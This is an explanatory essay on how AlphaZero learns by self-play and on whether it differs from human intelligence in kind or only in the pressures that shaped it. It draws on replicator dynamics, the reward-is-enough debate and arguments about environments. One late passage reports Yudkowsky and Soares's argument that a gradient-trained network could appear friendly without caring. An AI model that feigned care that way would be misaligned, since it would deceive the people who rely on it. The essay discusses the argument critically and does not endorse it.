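# Does AlphaZero-style self-play differ from human intelligence in kind, or only in the pressures that shaped it?

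## How AlphaZero learns, and what the question asks

AlphaZero is a computer program that plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go better than any human. DeepMind, Alphabet's artificial intelligence company, introduced it in December 2017. It learned each game by self-play, which means it played against copies of itself, starting from random moves, and used no human games. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after learning partly from human games, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go from self-play alone.

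AlphaZero can do nothing except play its board games. Some people conclude that it is different in kind from human intelligence, a powerful technique for a closed world of fixed rules. Others answer that learning under pressure produced both, and that AlphaZero learned in a far narrower environment than the one that shaped people. The two sides often argue about different claims, because "AlphaZero" can mean a finished player or the method that made it, and "different in kind" can mean at least four things. Both ambiguities are easier to resolve once we know how AlphaZero works.

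### The self-play loop

AlphaZero has two parts. The first, called the policy and value network, is a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. It takes a board position $s$ and returns a probability for every possible move, written $\mathbf{p}$, and a number $v$ between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end for the player to move. The second is Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead mainly along the lines of play that have seemed most promising so far.

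Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how the two parts train each other:

1. The network starts with random parameters, so its first suggestions are noise. In each position the program runs a search of 800 simulated continuations, which the network guides.
2. The search returns its own probabilities over moves, written $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, according to how often it visited each one. The program draws a move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, plays it, and does the same for the other side with the same network.
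3. When the game ends, the rules give the result $z$: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss.
4. Every position from the game becomes a training example. The program adjusts the network so that $\mathbf{p}$ moves closer to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $v$ moves closer to $z$. The adjusted network then plays the next games.

Self-play improves the network because the network plays better with search than without it. Training moves the network towards what the search found, so the next search starts from better suggestions and goes deeper into the lines that matter.

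### How the search picks a move

Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree of continuations the search has already explored. When it reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update the average value of every move along the path.

At each step of the walk the search has to choose between moves that have done well and moves it has hardly tried. Silver and colleagues put the rule in words: prefer a move with a low visit count, a high probability from the network and a high average value. Programmers usually write it as a score and take the move with the highest one:

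$$\text{score}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + k\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the simulations that went through move $a$, $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for the move, $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits to the move, and $N(s)$ is the number of visits to all moves from position $s$. The constant $k$ sets the weight on exploration.

Take a position with two candidate moves, A and B, and set $k = 1$. The network gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. After 64 simulations the search has visited A 55 times, with an average value of 0.20, and B 9 times, with an average value of 0.10. The square root of 64 is 8, so the scores are

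- A: 0.20 + 0.7 × 8 / 56 = 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30
- B: 0.10 + 0.3 × 8 / 10 = 0.10 + 0.24 = 0.34

The search takes B, although A has the higher average, because it has visited B so few times. Suppose the simulation through B ends in a position worth −0.30 to the player choosing the move. B's average drops to 0.06 over 10 visits, its score falls to about 0.28, and the next simulation goes to A, whose score is still about 0.30. If the new position had been worth +0.50 instead, B's average would have risen to 0.14 and its score to about 0.36, and the search would have stayed with B.

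Over 800 simulations, the visits concentrate on the moves that still look good after this probing. During training, the program adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the top of the tree so that it sometimes explores moves it currently rates as poor. In matches, it plays the most visited move instead of sampling.

### What the network takes from a game

Say the 800 simulations ended up split 600 to 200 between A and B. Then $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is (0.75, 0.25), while the network's own probabilities were (0.7, 0.3). Training reduces a quantity known as the loss, which measures how far the network was off:

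$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term $(z-v)^2$ penalises a bad forecast of the result. If the network estimated 0.2, the term is 1.44 if the player to move lost and 0.64 if that player won. The term $-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p}$ penalises a gap between the network's probabilities and the search's. In the example it is 0.568, and its minimum, reached when the two match exactly, is 0.562, so training nudges the 0.7 upwards. The last term keeps the network's parameters, together written $\theta$, from growing large, and $c$ is a small constant.

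The policy term does not depend on who won, so the network learns to imitate the search's choices in every position, including those of the losing side. The result affects the choice of moves only indirectly. It corrects the value estimates, the better estimates change how later searches distribute their visits, and the network then learns to imitate those searches. This indirectness affects how closely the process can be compared with natural selection.

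### Training scale and match results

DeepMind published two sets of figures on AlphaZero's training. The fuller set is in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018). In both sets, training ran for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (tensor processing units) playing the games.

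| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent in the matches | Stockfish, 2016 computer chess champion | Elmo, 2017 computer shogi champion | AlphaGo Zero, from its shorter training run |
| Self-play games, 2017 | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time, 2017 | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Training time, 2018 | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Result over 100 games, 2017 | 28 won, 72 drawn, 0 lost | 90 won, 2 drawn, 8 lost | 60 won, 40 lost |
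| Result of the final match, 2018 | 155 won, 839 drawn, 6 lost | 91.2% won | 61% won |

The 21 million Go games belong to the 34-hour run. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours, but it trained that quickly because it ran on so much hardware. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to about five years on one chip, and thirteen days to about 178 years. The number of games better shows how much experience AlphaZero had. A person who played ten games of chess a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, and AlphaZero played about 240 times as many.

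After the first chess match, Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, complained that the fixed minute per move made the engine's time management useless and that its memory tables were too small for the setup. For the final match, DeepMind gave each side three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and ran Stockfish on 44 processor cores, as in the computer championship. Silver and colleagues also played matches from common human openings, against a newer development version of Stockfish, and against a variant with a strong opening book. AlphaZero won every match, and it beat Stockfish even with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time.

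The Go result is less decisive than the chess and shogi results. AlphaZero's opponent was an AlphaGo Zero that had also trained for 700,000 steps. DeepMind (2017) had already reported that AlphaGo Zero kept improving over 40 days of self-play and became stronger than the version that beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. In all three games, AlphaZero played only other programs. It follows that AlphaZero is superhuman because programs of this class already beat human champions. Nobody disputes this for chess and Go, and it had only recently become true for shogi.

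### Player, procedure and design

Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game, so the network that plays chess can't play shogi or Go. They used the same algorithm for all three games, with nearly the same settings. "AlphaZero's intelligence" can therefore refer to the trained player, meaning one finished network together with its search, or to the learning procedure, meaning the algorithm that can produce another such player when run on another game. The design process is the work engineers did to arrive at that procedure. The trained player, the learning procedure and the design process each have a rough human counterpart.

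| | In AlphaZero | Human counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained player | A fixed network and its search, for one game | An adult's skill | An adult has many skills in one head and keeps learning while using them |
| Learning procedure | The self-play algorithm | Learning over a lifetime | A person brings earlier learning to a new task; AlphaZero starts each game from random parameters |
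| Design process | Engineers' work on AlphaZero and its predecessors | Evolution by natural selection | Engineers plan ahead and borrow ideas; natural selection does neither |

Many loose arguments come from mixing the rows. For example, people point out that a chess champion can also cook dinner and raise a child, while AlphaZero only plays chess. That is true, but it compares a person who has learned in many settings for decades with a player trained in only one, so it doesn't show what the same learning procedure could have produced in other settings. The opposite mistake is to credit the trained player with the procedure's breadth, as if a single trained player had mastered three games and could switch between them.

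The learning procedure also had assumptions built in, even though AlphaZero started from random play. Every learner has an inductive bias, which is the set of assumptions its design gives it before it has any experience. Silver and colleagues list what they supplied. They matched the network's inputs and outputs to the grid of the board. They gave the search the complete rules, which it uses to work out the position after any sequence of moves and to score finished games. They scaled the exploration noise to the typical number of legal moves, and used the typical length of a game to decide when to stop an overlong one and call it a draw. People also designed the encoding of each game's positions, which the network receives as a stack of grids, 17 for Go, 119 for chess and 362 for shogi.

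AlphaZero uses a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors all over the board. That suits Go, where local fights work the same way in any region and the rules depend on which points are adjacent. It suits chess less well, since a pawn can advance two squares only from its starting rank and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in both games, so the fit between network and game cannot have been decisive. The way moves were encoded also mattered little in chess and shogi, where a simpler way of listing them gave almost the same final strength, with slightly slower training.

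A newborn child also has structure that it did not learn, and far more than AlphaZero has. Evolution shaped the human brain over a very long time, whereas AlphaZero's parameters start as random numbers. AlphaZero's training therefore corresponds partly to human evolution and partly to childhood learning. The table's second and third rows simplify this, and comparisons of how much experience a person and a program need are inexact for the same reason.

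AlphaZero followed several earlier chess programs that learned. NeuroChess, an early attempt at a self-improving program, used 175 hand-chosen features and won 13% of its games against GnuChess, a standard program of the time. KnightCap later reached the level of a human master after training against a strong computer opponent, and Giraffe, which learned by self-play, came close to the level of international masters. All of these programs kept the traditional style of chess search with its many hand-made refinements. AlphaZero's designers replaced that search and also removed parts of AlphaGo Zero that worked only for Go. This history resembles selection in that researchers kept the changes that won games and dropped the rest, but they understood why many of the changes should help before trying them.

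### How literally "selective pressure" applies

In biology, selection needs a population whose members vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of offspring. AlphaGo Zero had one step that resembled this. After each round of training, the new network played against the best one so far. If the new network won more than 55% of the games, it generated the next batch of self-play games. Otherwise, the previous best network continued to generate them.

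Even this was a limited form of selection, with one incumbent and one challenger. The challenger came from deliberate adjustment rather than the random mutation found in biology. AlphaZero then dropped the contest. Silver and colleagues explain that it keeps a single network, updates it continually and always plays with the latest version, even if that version is no better than the one before. Its success in chess and shogi shows that this kind of learning can work without a contest between whole networks.

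AlphaZero's network learns by gradient descent. For each parameter, the program calculates which direction of change would reduce the loss and moves the parameter a small step that way. It revises a single network, without the competition, reproduction and dying out among many organisms that drive evolution. It also has an explicit target, since the designers wrote the loss as a formula, while no organism contains a formula for its own fitness.

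So selective pressure shaped AlphaZero only in the wider sense that something in training favours some behaviours over others. The rules do this by defining which results count as good, the search by concentrating visits on moves that hold up under examination, and the opponent by exploiting whatever weaknesses it can find. The opponent is the same network, so it grows stronger exactly as fast as the player does. A sequence of ever harder challenges that arises because the other players are learning too is called an autocurriculum. A random player first learns to beat random play, and by then its opponent no longer plays randomly.

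Whether learning and natural selection are alike in some deeper mathematical sense is a separate question that belongs with the theory. The view that pressure explains both AlphaZero and human intelligence requires only that the pressures determine most of the result, whatever process does the adjusting, so the two processes don't have to be identical. Someone who holds the other view can accept everything in the last paragraph and still argue that the system under pressure sets limits that no pressure can change.

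### Four senses of "in kind"

Two systems differ in mechanism when they compute their answers in different ways, as Stockfish and AlphaZero do. The 2016 Stockfish scored a position by adding up weighted features that people had designed, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, and it valued a move by assuming the best reply at every turn. AlphaZero scores positions with its network and averages those scores over a whole branch of the tree, so the network's errors partly cancel out. In the *Science* matches, Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 60,000. Yet both play excellent chess and nothing else, so a difference in mechanism need not show up in what a system can do. Differences in mechanism also come in degrees. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) estimate in *AlphaZero*, a post on DeepMind's website, that a human grandmaster searches hundreds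 of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands and conventional engines tens of millions.

A difference in range means that one system can do many more kinds of task than the other. Nobody disputes that a person has an enormously wider range than AlphaZero's trained player. But this does little to settle the question, because we should expect a narrow player whether the board game limited AlphaZero or AlphaZero is a different kind of thing.

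The real dispute is over a difference in learning ability, which exists if one system's learning procedure could not acquire what the other's can, whatever the environment. To establish such a difference, one would have to show that AlphaZero's procedure would fail to learn something humans learn, such as language, even in surroundings that offered everything a child gets. Its failure to learn language from chess is not enough, because no human would learn language from chess either. It would face obvious obstacles in a child's surroundings, since AlphaZero as DeepMind built it needs exact rules for its look-ahead, a full view of the position, a known list of possible moves and a final score. Silver and colleagues claim only that it could master "potentially any perfect information game", which excludes both poker and conversation.

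But people can disagree about which of these needs are essential, since engineers can modify a procedure and keep its core. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a later DeepMind program that matched AlphaZero's strength without being given the rules to use when looking ahead. Anyone who asserts or denies a difference in learning ability has to decide whether MuZero is the same procedure in a harder setting or a new one, and people seldom state their answer.

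Last, two systems differ in goals if one has wants that guide it across many situations and the other does not. During a game AlphaZero's moves all tend towards a win, so it is natural to describe the program as trying to win, but this goal does not extend beyond the game. A person's wish for security or respect shapes what they do at work, at home and at the chessboard, and it persists when circumstances change. One can see this contrast as a deep fact about the two systems, or trace it to AlphaZero's training signal, which was a single number at the end of each game and so gave the network no other goal.

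Two systems could differ in one of these senses but not another. They could use quite different mechanisms and have the same learning ability, or share a mechanism and differ vastly in range. Formal definitions of intelligence weight these senses differently, and some leave out mechanism altogether.

Distinguishing procedure from design also allows an intermediate position. Someone might hold that AlphaZero's learning procedure could never produce anything like a human mind, in any environment, and also that the human learning procedure is a product of pressure, because natural selection built it. On this view, the two procedures do differ in learning ability, but the pressures that shaped their designs explain the difference. Someone who says "it's all pressure" and someone who says "it's a different kind of thing" could then both be right, about different rows of the table.

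### A test for sorting the evidence

To separate the effects of the environment from those of the learner, we need to vary one at a time. If very different learners behave alike in the same environment, the environment mostly determined their behavior. If they behave differently, the learner's structure matters. We can also run the same learning procedure in richer environments. If it then produces players with broader abilities, the board game was limiting the procedure. If the players stay narrow however rich the environment, the limit lies in the procedure itself.

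AlphaZero's history includes small versions of both experiments. AlphaGo Zero used the symmetry of the Go board to get eight training examples from each position, and it used the acceptance test. AlphaZero did neither, and won 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. Changing the learner therefore had little effect, but the change was minor, since the two programs share their type of network and most of their search.

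People and AlphaZero are a much more distant pair of learners in the same environment. AlphaZero never saw a human game, yet during training it frequently played each of the twelve most popular human chess openings. Silver and colleagues found less agreement in shogi, where AlphaZero often played one of the two most common human openings but rarely the other, departing from it on the first move. Some of the overlap in chess must reflect how few sensible ways there are to begin a game. Still, we would expect such agreement if the game rewards certain play regardless of who is learning it.

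For the other half of the test, DeepMind used one procedure to train a separate player for each of three games. All three players were strong, but none could play the others' games. The procedure was general enough to handle a change of environment, but the change didn't make any single player broader. However, each player trained on only one game, so nothing in its training pushed it to become broader. The three games are also similar, since each has two players, a grid, full view of the board and a clear result. The learner also changed somewhat between games, because people designed a new encoding of the board for each one.

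Nobody can rerun human evolution. Only one lineage led to human intelligence, and its environment and learning machinery changed together over millions of years, each partly in response to the other. To separate their effects, researchers have to compare species, which always differ in other ways too.

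## Theory: how far the environment decides what a learner becomes

People who think the environment explains most of the difference between AlphaZero and humans have had to argue largely from theory, because nobody can rerun evolution in a different world. They point out that a simple form of learning from reward obeys the same equation as natural selection. This mathematical result is sound, but it applies to learners much simpler than AlphaZero. They also conjecture that any learner good at collecting reward would develop general intelligence in a rich enough world. This conjecture is much broader, and nobody has proved it.

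### Learning as selection among behaviours

Take a learner that can behave in several ways and has a probability for each. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes an old rule for such a learner, cross-learning. The learner tries a behaviour, receives a payoff between 0 and 1, and raises the probability of whatever it just did, by more when the payoff was high. The other probabilities shrink to make room. If the learner tries behaviour $a$ and receives $u_a$, the probabilities $x$ change as follows, where the small number $\alpha$ sets the size of the step:

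$$x_a \to x_a + \alpha u_a(1-x_a), \qquad x_b \to x_b - \alpha u_a x_b \ \text{ for every other behaviour } b$$

Nothing in this rule compares one behaviour with another. The comparison comes from averaging. Behaviour $a$ gains each time the learner tries it, which happens with probability $x_a$, and loses a little each time the learner tries anything else. Its expected change is

$$x_a\,\alpha u_a(1-x_a) - \sum_{b\neq a} x_b\,\alpha u_b\, x_a = \alpha\, x_a\,(u_a - \bar u)$$

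where $\bar u$ is the average payoff, weighted by how often the learner tries each behaviour. Without the step size $\alpha$, the right-hand side is the replicator equation. Biologists use it to describe a population whose types reproduce at different rates: a type's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average.

Suppose behaviour A has probability 0.2 and payoff 0.9, behaviour B has probability 0.8 and payoff 0.4, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The average payoff is 0.5.

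- With probability 0.2 the learner tries A, and A's probability rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.072.
- With probability 0.8 it tries B, and A's probability falls by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.008.

The expected change is 0.2 × 0.072 − 0.8 × 0.008 = 0.008, which matches the formula's result, 0.1 × 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.008. In a population of animals where 20% are type A, and type A multiplies at a rate of 0.9 while the other type multiplies at 0.4, type A's share also grows by about 0.008 over a tenth of a unit of time.

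Four times out of five, this learner tries B and reinforces it, which moves it the wrong way. It resembles selection only over many small steps. Garrido-Merchán credits the full result to Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin, who proved in 1997 that as the steps shrink, the learner's path over any fixed stretch of time converges to the path given by the replicator equation. According to a lemma in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025), the result also holds for two learners who play each other, which is a simple kind of self-play.

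The parallel extends to extinction and mutation. In *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020), a cross-learner with two behaviours stops changing once the probability of one reaches zero, so the lost behaviour never returns. Exploration restores lost variety in learners, as mutation does in biology. When a learner keeps a fixed amount of randomness in its choices, its equation can gain a second term that pushes it towards trying every behaviour equally. The match is close but not exact. In *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026), the equations for a population of learners contain the same selection term as the replicator equation, but mutation enters them differently.

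All this supports the idea that learning and evolution are two cases of one process. But the equation covers only a fixed list of behaviours, so it doesn't explain where new ones come from. A chess program's list contains only chess moves, and no payoff can add any other behaviour to it.

### Payoffs that fix the outcome, and payoffs that leave it open

Sometimes the payoffs alone decide where such learning ends up. In the hawk–dove game, two animals contest a prize worth 2. Two doves share it, and a hawk takes all of it from a dove. Two hawks fight, and the loser's injury costs 4, so each hawk averages −1. Hawks do well among doves and badly among hawks, so the population settles at half hawks, where both types average the same payoff. That fraction is the prize divided by the cost, so if the prize were worth 1, only a quarter would be hawks. Garrido-Merchán concludes that anyone who wants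 a less aggressive population of self-interested learners has to change the prize or the cost, because changing the algorithm would not help.

In the stag hunt, by contrast, the outcome depends on how the hunters learn. Two hunters get 4 each if both go after a stag. A hunter who goes after hares gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 1. Under the replicator equation, a population ends up hunting stags if more than two-thirds start out doing so, and hares if fewer do. Garrido-Merchán calculates that hunters who revise their choice one at a time, and only rarely make mistakes, both hunt hares more than 99.99% of the time. They would each get more if both hunted stags, but hares are the safer choice if the partner makes a mistake.

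If general intelligence is like the share of hawks, any decent learner in our ancestors' position would have arrived at it. But it could instead be like the stag, in which case a learner could stay with a safe, narrow solution indefinitely while a better one was available.

### Where the equation stops fitting deep networks

A deep network computes the probabilities of all its behaviours from shared parameters, which training adjusts. The policy gradient, a common way to train a network from reward, moves these parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares this method with the replicator equation for networks that turn scores into probabilities in the standard way. In the replicator equation, a behaviour's score changes in proportion to its advantage over the average. Under the policy gradient, the change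 is also proportional to the behaviour's current probability, so a good behaviour that the learner rarely tries becomes more likely only very slowly.

With the payoffs from the example above and A at 20%, A grows at a rate of 0.08 under the replicator equation and 0.026 under the policy gradient, about a third as fast. At 1%, the rates are 0.005 and 0.0001, so the policy gradient is about fifty times slower. Larger steps would speed up both cases, but the rare behaviour would still lag.

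This matters in self-play because the opponent keeps changing, and a move that was worth dropping early on may become good later. Hennes and colleagues illustrated this with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side. The opponent showed heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, and the learner also had a third option that always lost. The policy-gradient learner adapted so slowly that its shortfall, compared with the best single choice, grew in proportion to the length of the game. For a learner closely related to the replicator equation, the shortfall stayed constant. Hennes and colleagues then changed one line of the policy-gradient algorithm to bring replicator-style learning to deep networks. However, Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, describe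 the two rules' expected updates as nearly identical. They find the substantial difference in updates from single sampled actions, where the replicator-style rule is noisier.

Shared parameters also weaken the link. In the replicator equation, each behaviour becomes more or less common according to its own payoff. In a network, making a move more likely in one position also changes its probability in many others, and the network's structure determines which ones. AlphaZero's convolutional network, for instance, applies what it learns in one corner of the Go board to the others. The replicator equation has no term for this generalisation, which AlphaZero needs to play well in positions it has never seen.

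The replicator equation is only an analogy for AlphaZero, whose policy is even further from it because the policy learns to imitate the search rather than learning directly from payoffs. Training changes a move's score in proportion to the gap between the search's probability for that move and the network's, regardless of the move's value. Anything resembling selection happens inside the search, where visits shift towards moves that still look good as the search goes deeper.

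### The conjecture that reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the most ambitious case that the environment decides what a learner becomes. David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaZero, and his three colleagues hypothesise that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it hid them and bluff rivals who might steal them. It doesn't need separate goals for perception, memory and social skill, because it would go hungry without these abilities. Silver and colleagues think that even an odd reward would be enough to produce intelligence in a complicated enough world. An agent that scored a point for each round pebble it collected might need to understand tides, persuade people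 to help, and eventually build a company.

Silver and colleagues use AlphaZero as one of their main examples. Go researchers had treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems, each with its own objective, and had struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero developed all these abilities as one skill, using a single reward at the end of the game. In chess, the same method produced different abilities, such as judging the mobility of pieces. Silver and colleagues infer that richer environments could yield more abilities, perhaps eventually all those associated with intelligence. They argue that general intelligence would follow because humans and animals face so many situations in one continuous life that pursuing a single reward requires the flexibility to pursue many smaller goals.

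The reward-is-enough hypothesis is the most developed form of the view that only the pressures differ. It is limited to what a good reward-maximising agent would do, and Silver and colleagues allow that such an agent may need algorithms nobody has discovered yet. They also conjecture that powerful agents that learn from reward would become intelligent in practice, but they concede that this depends on the environment, the learning algorithm and the inductive biases, and that one can construct environments in which learning fails. Someone could therefore accept the hypothesis and still believe that AlphaZero's procedure would never learn language, however rich its environment.

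The reviewer in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and said it rested on assertion rather than evidence. The charge of vagueness is partly fair, since any behaviour maximises some reward if we choose the reward afterwards. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this but make a stronger claim, that abilities arise from simple rewards that nobody designed to produce those abilities. Researchers can test this by training agents on one simple reward in richer and richer worlds. But Silver and colleagues admit that the examples in their 2021 paper (board games, Atari games and robot grasping) are all narrow.

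Glukhov (2022) argues in *Reward is not enough* that reward maximisation fails to explain many of the activities on the list, including language, perception and evolution itself, and that the hypothesis overlaps with radical behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by its history of reinforcement. Silver and colleagues had already distinguished reinforcement learning from behaviourism on the grounds that it lets an agent build and use an internal state. That is a fair reply, but it makes part of the explanation depend on the agent's internal machinery, which the hypothesis does not specify. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes the assumption that reward is a single number. Silver and colleagues hold that one number can represent a weighted mix of objectives, and they regard methods that keep objectives separate as special cases. A single number suits chess,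 where only the result counts, but less obviously suits an animal weighing food against danger.

The forum post *Reward Is Not Enough* raises the most useful objection on the question of learning ability. In its example, a camper called Ned sees a moving black shape, recognises it as a spider and is frightened. If the fright penalised everything his brain had just done, he would sensibly become less keen on camping, but he would also become worse at recognising spiders. Brains must therefore train perception with some signal other than the main reward. AlphaZero has a similar division on a small scale, since its value estimate is trained to match the result of the game and optimism is not rewarded. Silver and colleagues can accommodate this, because they allow agents to learn from additional signals. But which part learns from which signal depends on the learner's design, and a poor choice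 could ruin learning in any environment.

### Opponents who keep changing the problem

If rich environments produce intelligence, something has to make them rich. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) calls the labour of building new environments by hand the "problem problem", and uses Go to show how adding an opponent can avoid it. Suppose one person places black stones on an empty 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge, and a player who finds it has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent with white stones turns the game into Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

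The opponent turns the game into an autocurriculum. Neither player has to seek novelty, because old habits stop working. Leibo and colleagues see the same process in evolution. Early photosynthesising organisms released the oxygen that later species came to depend on, and some theories of human evolution rest on companions becoming ever more cunning as they competed to outwit one another. AlphaGo Zero, a program in the same family as AlphaZero, also fits the pattern. It rediscovered several standard human opening sequences, then abandoned some of them for new variations.

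Such a process can also go in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, when players favour rock, paper does better and becomes more common, which then favours scissors, and then rock again. Garrido-Merchán simulated the replicator equation for this game, starting from 40% rock, 35% paper and 25% scissors. After 50,000 steps, rock stood at 41.9%, and the mixture was still circling the balanced strategy without getting closer. Its average score was zero throughout, just as it would have been if learning had finished. Designers of self-play programs usually guard against such circles by keeping older versions as opponents. AlphaZero trained only against its latest version and still improved, which suggests that circles did little harm in its training.

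Another limit, more important for the comparison with people, is that AlphaZero's task is always chess, even as its opponent gets harder to beat. Human rivals also change the rules, by inventing farming, money and courts, and everyone else has to adapt. Leibo and colleagues think humans avoided cycling through the same strategies because an exceptionally long cultural memory let them build on earlier inventions. They attribute our greatest achievements to communities rather than individuals. If they are right, comparing AlphaZero, which inherits only its own parameters, with a single grandmaster leaves out much of what made the grandmaster capable, including centuries of other people's games.

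### When failure means death

Andrej Karpathy, in his November 2025 essay *The space of minds*, also considers pressure the most important difference between animals and language models, because it determines where a system is heading in the long run. He describes animals as living in adversarial "self-play environments" with many tasks, where failing at any task means death, and he thinks this pushes them towards general intelligence. Language models learn mostly by imitating human text, and then from rewards for solving problems and from users' approval. Karpathy lists other differences too, including the material the two run on and their learning algorithms.

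Karpathy doesn't discuss AlphaZero, which falls between his two cases. Like an animal, it faces opponents that adapt to it, but it has only one task and doesn't die when it loses. On his account, we should expect such a learner to become a brilliant specialist, as AlphaZero did. However, mortal danger can't be enough to produce generality, since bacteria and beetles also die when they fail and have remained specialists. An organism must also have a body and brain that can make use of broader abilities.

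### How many environments lead to general intelligence

An environment can produce general intelligence only if a general agent does better there than a narrow one, and training can get from the narrow agent to the general one. The first condition can hold without the second, because gradient descent improves a network in small steps and can get stuck at a narrow solution that no small step improves. Some AI researchers use the term "easy paths hypothesis" for the claim that many environments meet both conditions. The hard paths hypothesis is that few do, and that most training ends in specialised skill even where general intelligence would score higher.

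When this debate took shape in 2020, the history of AI mostly supported hard paths. Researchers had trained programs on tasks that seemed to demand general intelligence, such as chess, Go and the video game StarCraft, and each program became good at its task and nothing else. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released that year, was evidence for the other side, because learning to predict text gave it a wide range of abilities. Even proponents of hard paths moved somewhat towards that side. Later language models are broader still, but their training text is a product of human intelligence, so they don't show that generality would arise in a world without it.

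Human existence proves that an environment nobody designed can produce general intelligence, but we can infer very little from it about how often this happens, because the evidence is biased. Only a generally intelligent species can ask how general intelligence arises, so every species that asks will find that its own past was suitable, whether such pasts are common or extraordinarily rare.

A thought experiment is meant to get around the bias. Suppose every animal species had as many neurons as humans have, with no added weight or energy use, and their brains evolved for a hundred million years while their bodies stayed the same. If easy paths are common, many species should end up doing advanced mathematics. Proponents of hard paths expect that few would, because many animals are too solitary to need language or lack the hands for complex tools. That expectation is an intuition, and the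 thought experiment doesn't remove the bias entirely, because chimpanzees share most of our evolutionary history and so would also share any luck in it that helped us.

Others deny that the environment is the main difficulty. In 2020, some of them argued that the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, could never reason, and that a better architecture would become generally intelligent from the same text. Later systems count against the strong form of this argument, since transformer language models learned to solve multi-step reasoning problems, largely through training that rewarded them for working through a problem before answering. Others objected that researchers already had more environments than they could use. Progress in Go had not been held up by the lack of a simulator, and researchers still could not build a single agent that mastered all the standard Atari games. This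 is a good argument that tasks were not in short supply, but a different kind of task might still have taught agents more.

Language also shows that an environment can become easier over time. Language was hard to evolve because speech is of little use until someone understands it. A child born today, or a program trained on human text, starts in a world where others already use language.

### Gradient descent in a human-like world

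In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the right environment would not be enough to produce a human-like mind, because gradient descent would give a different result from natural selection even in an environment exactly like ours. Everything natural selection learns has to fit into the genome, which has 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Natural selection also adds only a handful of bits in each generation. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly and can store an enormous number of separate patterns.

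Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is friendship. Looking like good friends helped our ancestors, but a genome has no room for instructions on how to appear friendly in every situation. Natural selection instead produced people who really do care about their friends, which takes less genetic information. A network trained by gradient descent has room for the instructions, so it could appear friendly without caring. They add that evolution probably wouldn't produce the same result again if it restarted from something like a jellyfish.

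The genome does have a small capacity, but the explanation of friendship is a plausible guess. That explanation also concerns what a mind wants more than what it can do. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that gradient descent would fail to produce intelligence, so someone can accept their whole argument and still think that the environment decides which abilities develop. They also compare the evolution of the human brain with the training of a network. Genes lay out an infant's brain, but experience then changes its connections for decades, and those changes don't have to be encoded in the genome. Silver and colleagues make this distinction when they suggest that evolutionary fitness explains a baby's brain and that trial-and-error learning helps to explain an adult's. The genetic bottleneck should therefore matter far more for inborn drives such as fear and attachment than for skills such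 as chess.

### Why no learner is best in every environment

Suppose a learner sees two outcomes, each either 0 or 1, and has to predict a third. There are eight possible sequences. A learner that expects repetition predicts that the third outcome will match the second, and is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111. A learner that expects alternation is right for the other four. Any other fixed rule is also right for four of the eight, because each opening pair has two possible continuations and the rule predicts one of them. If all eight sequences are equally likely, every learner therefore has the same chance of being right.

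According to the no-free-lunch theorem, all learners are equally good at predicting what they haven't yet seen when their performance is averaged evenly over every logically possible world. In practice those worlds are not equally likely. Objects persist, neighbouring places resemble each other, and what worked yesterday often works today. A learner that expects such regularities can do better than one that doesn't in practically every environment either will meet. So the theorem allows one learner to be far more general than another in the real world, and it doesn't rule out human-like breadth in a machine.

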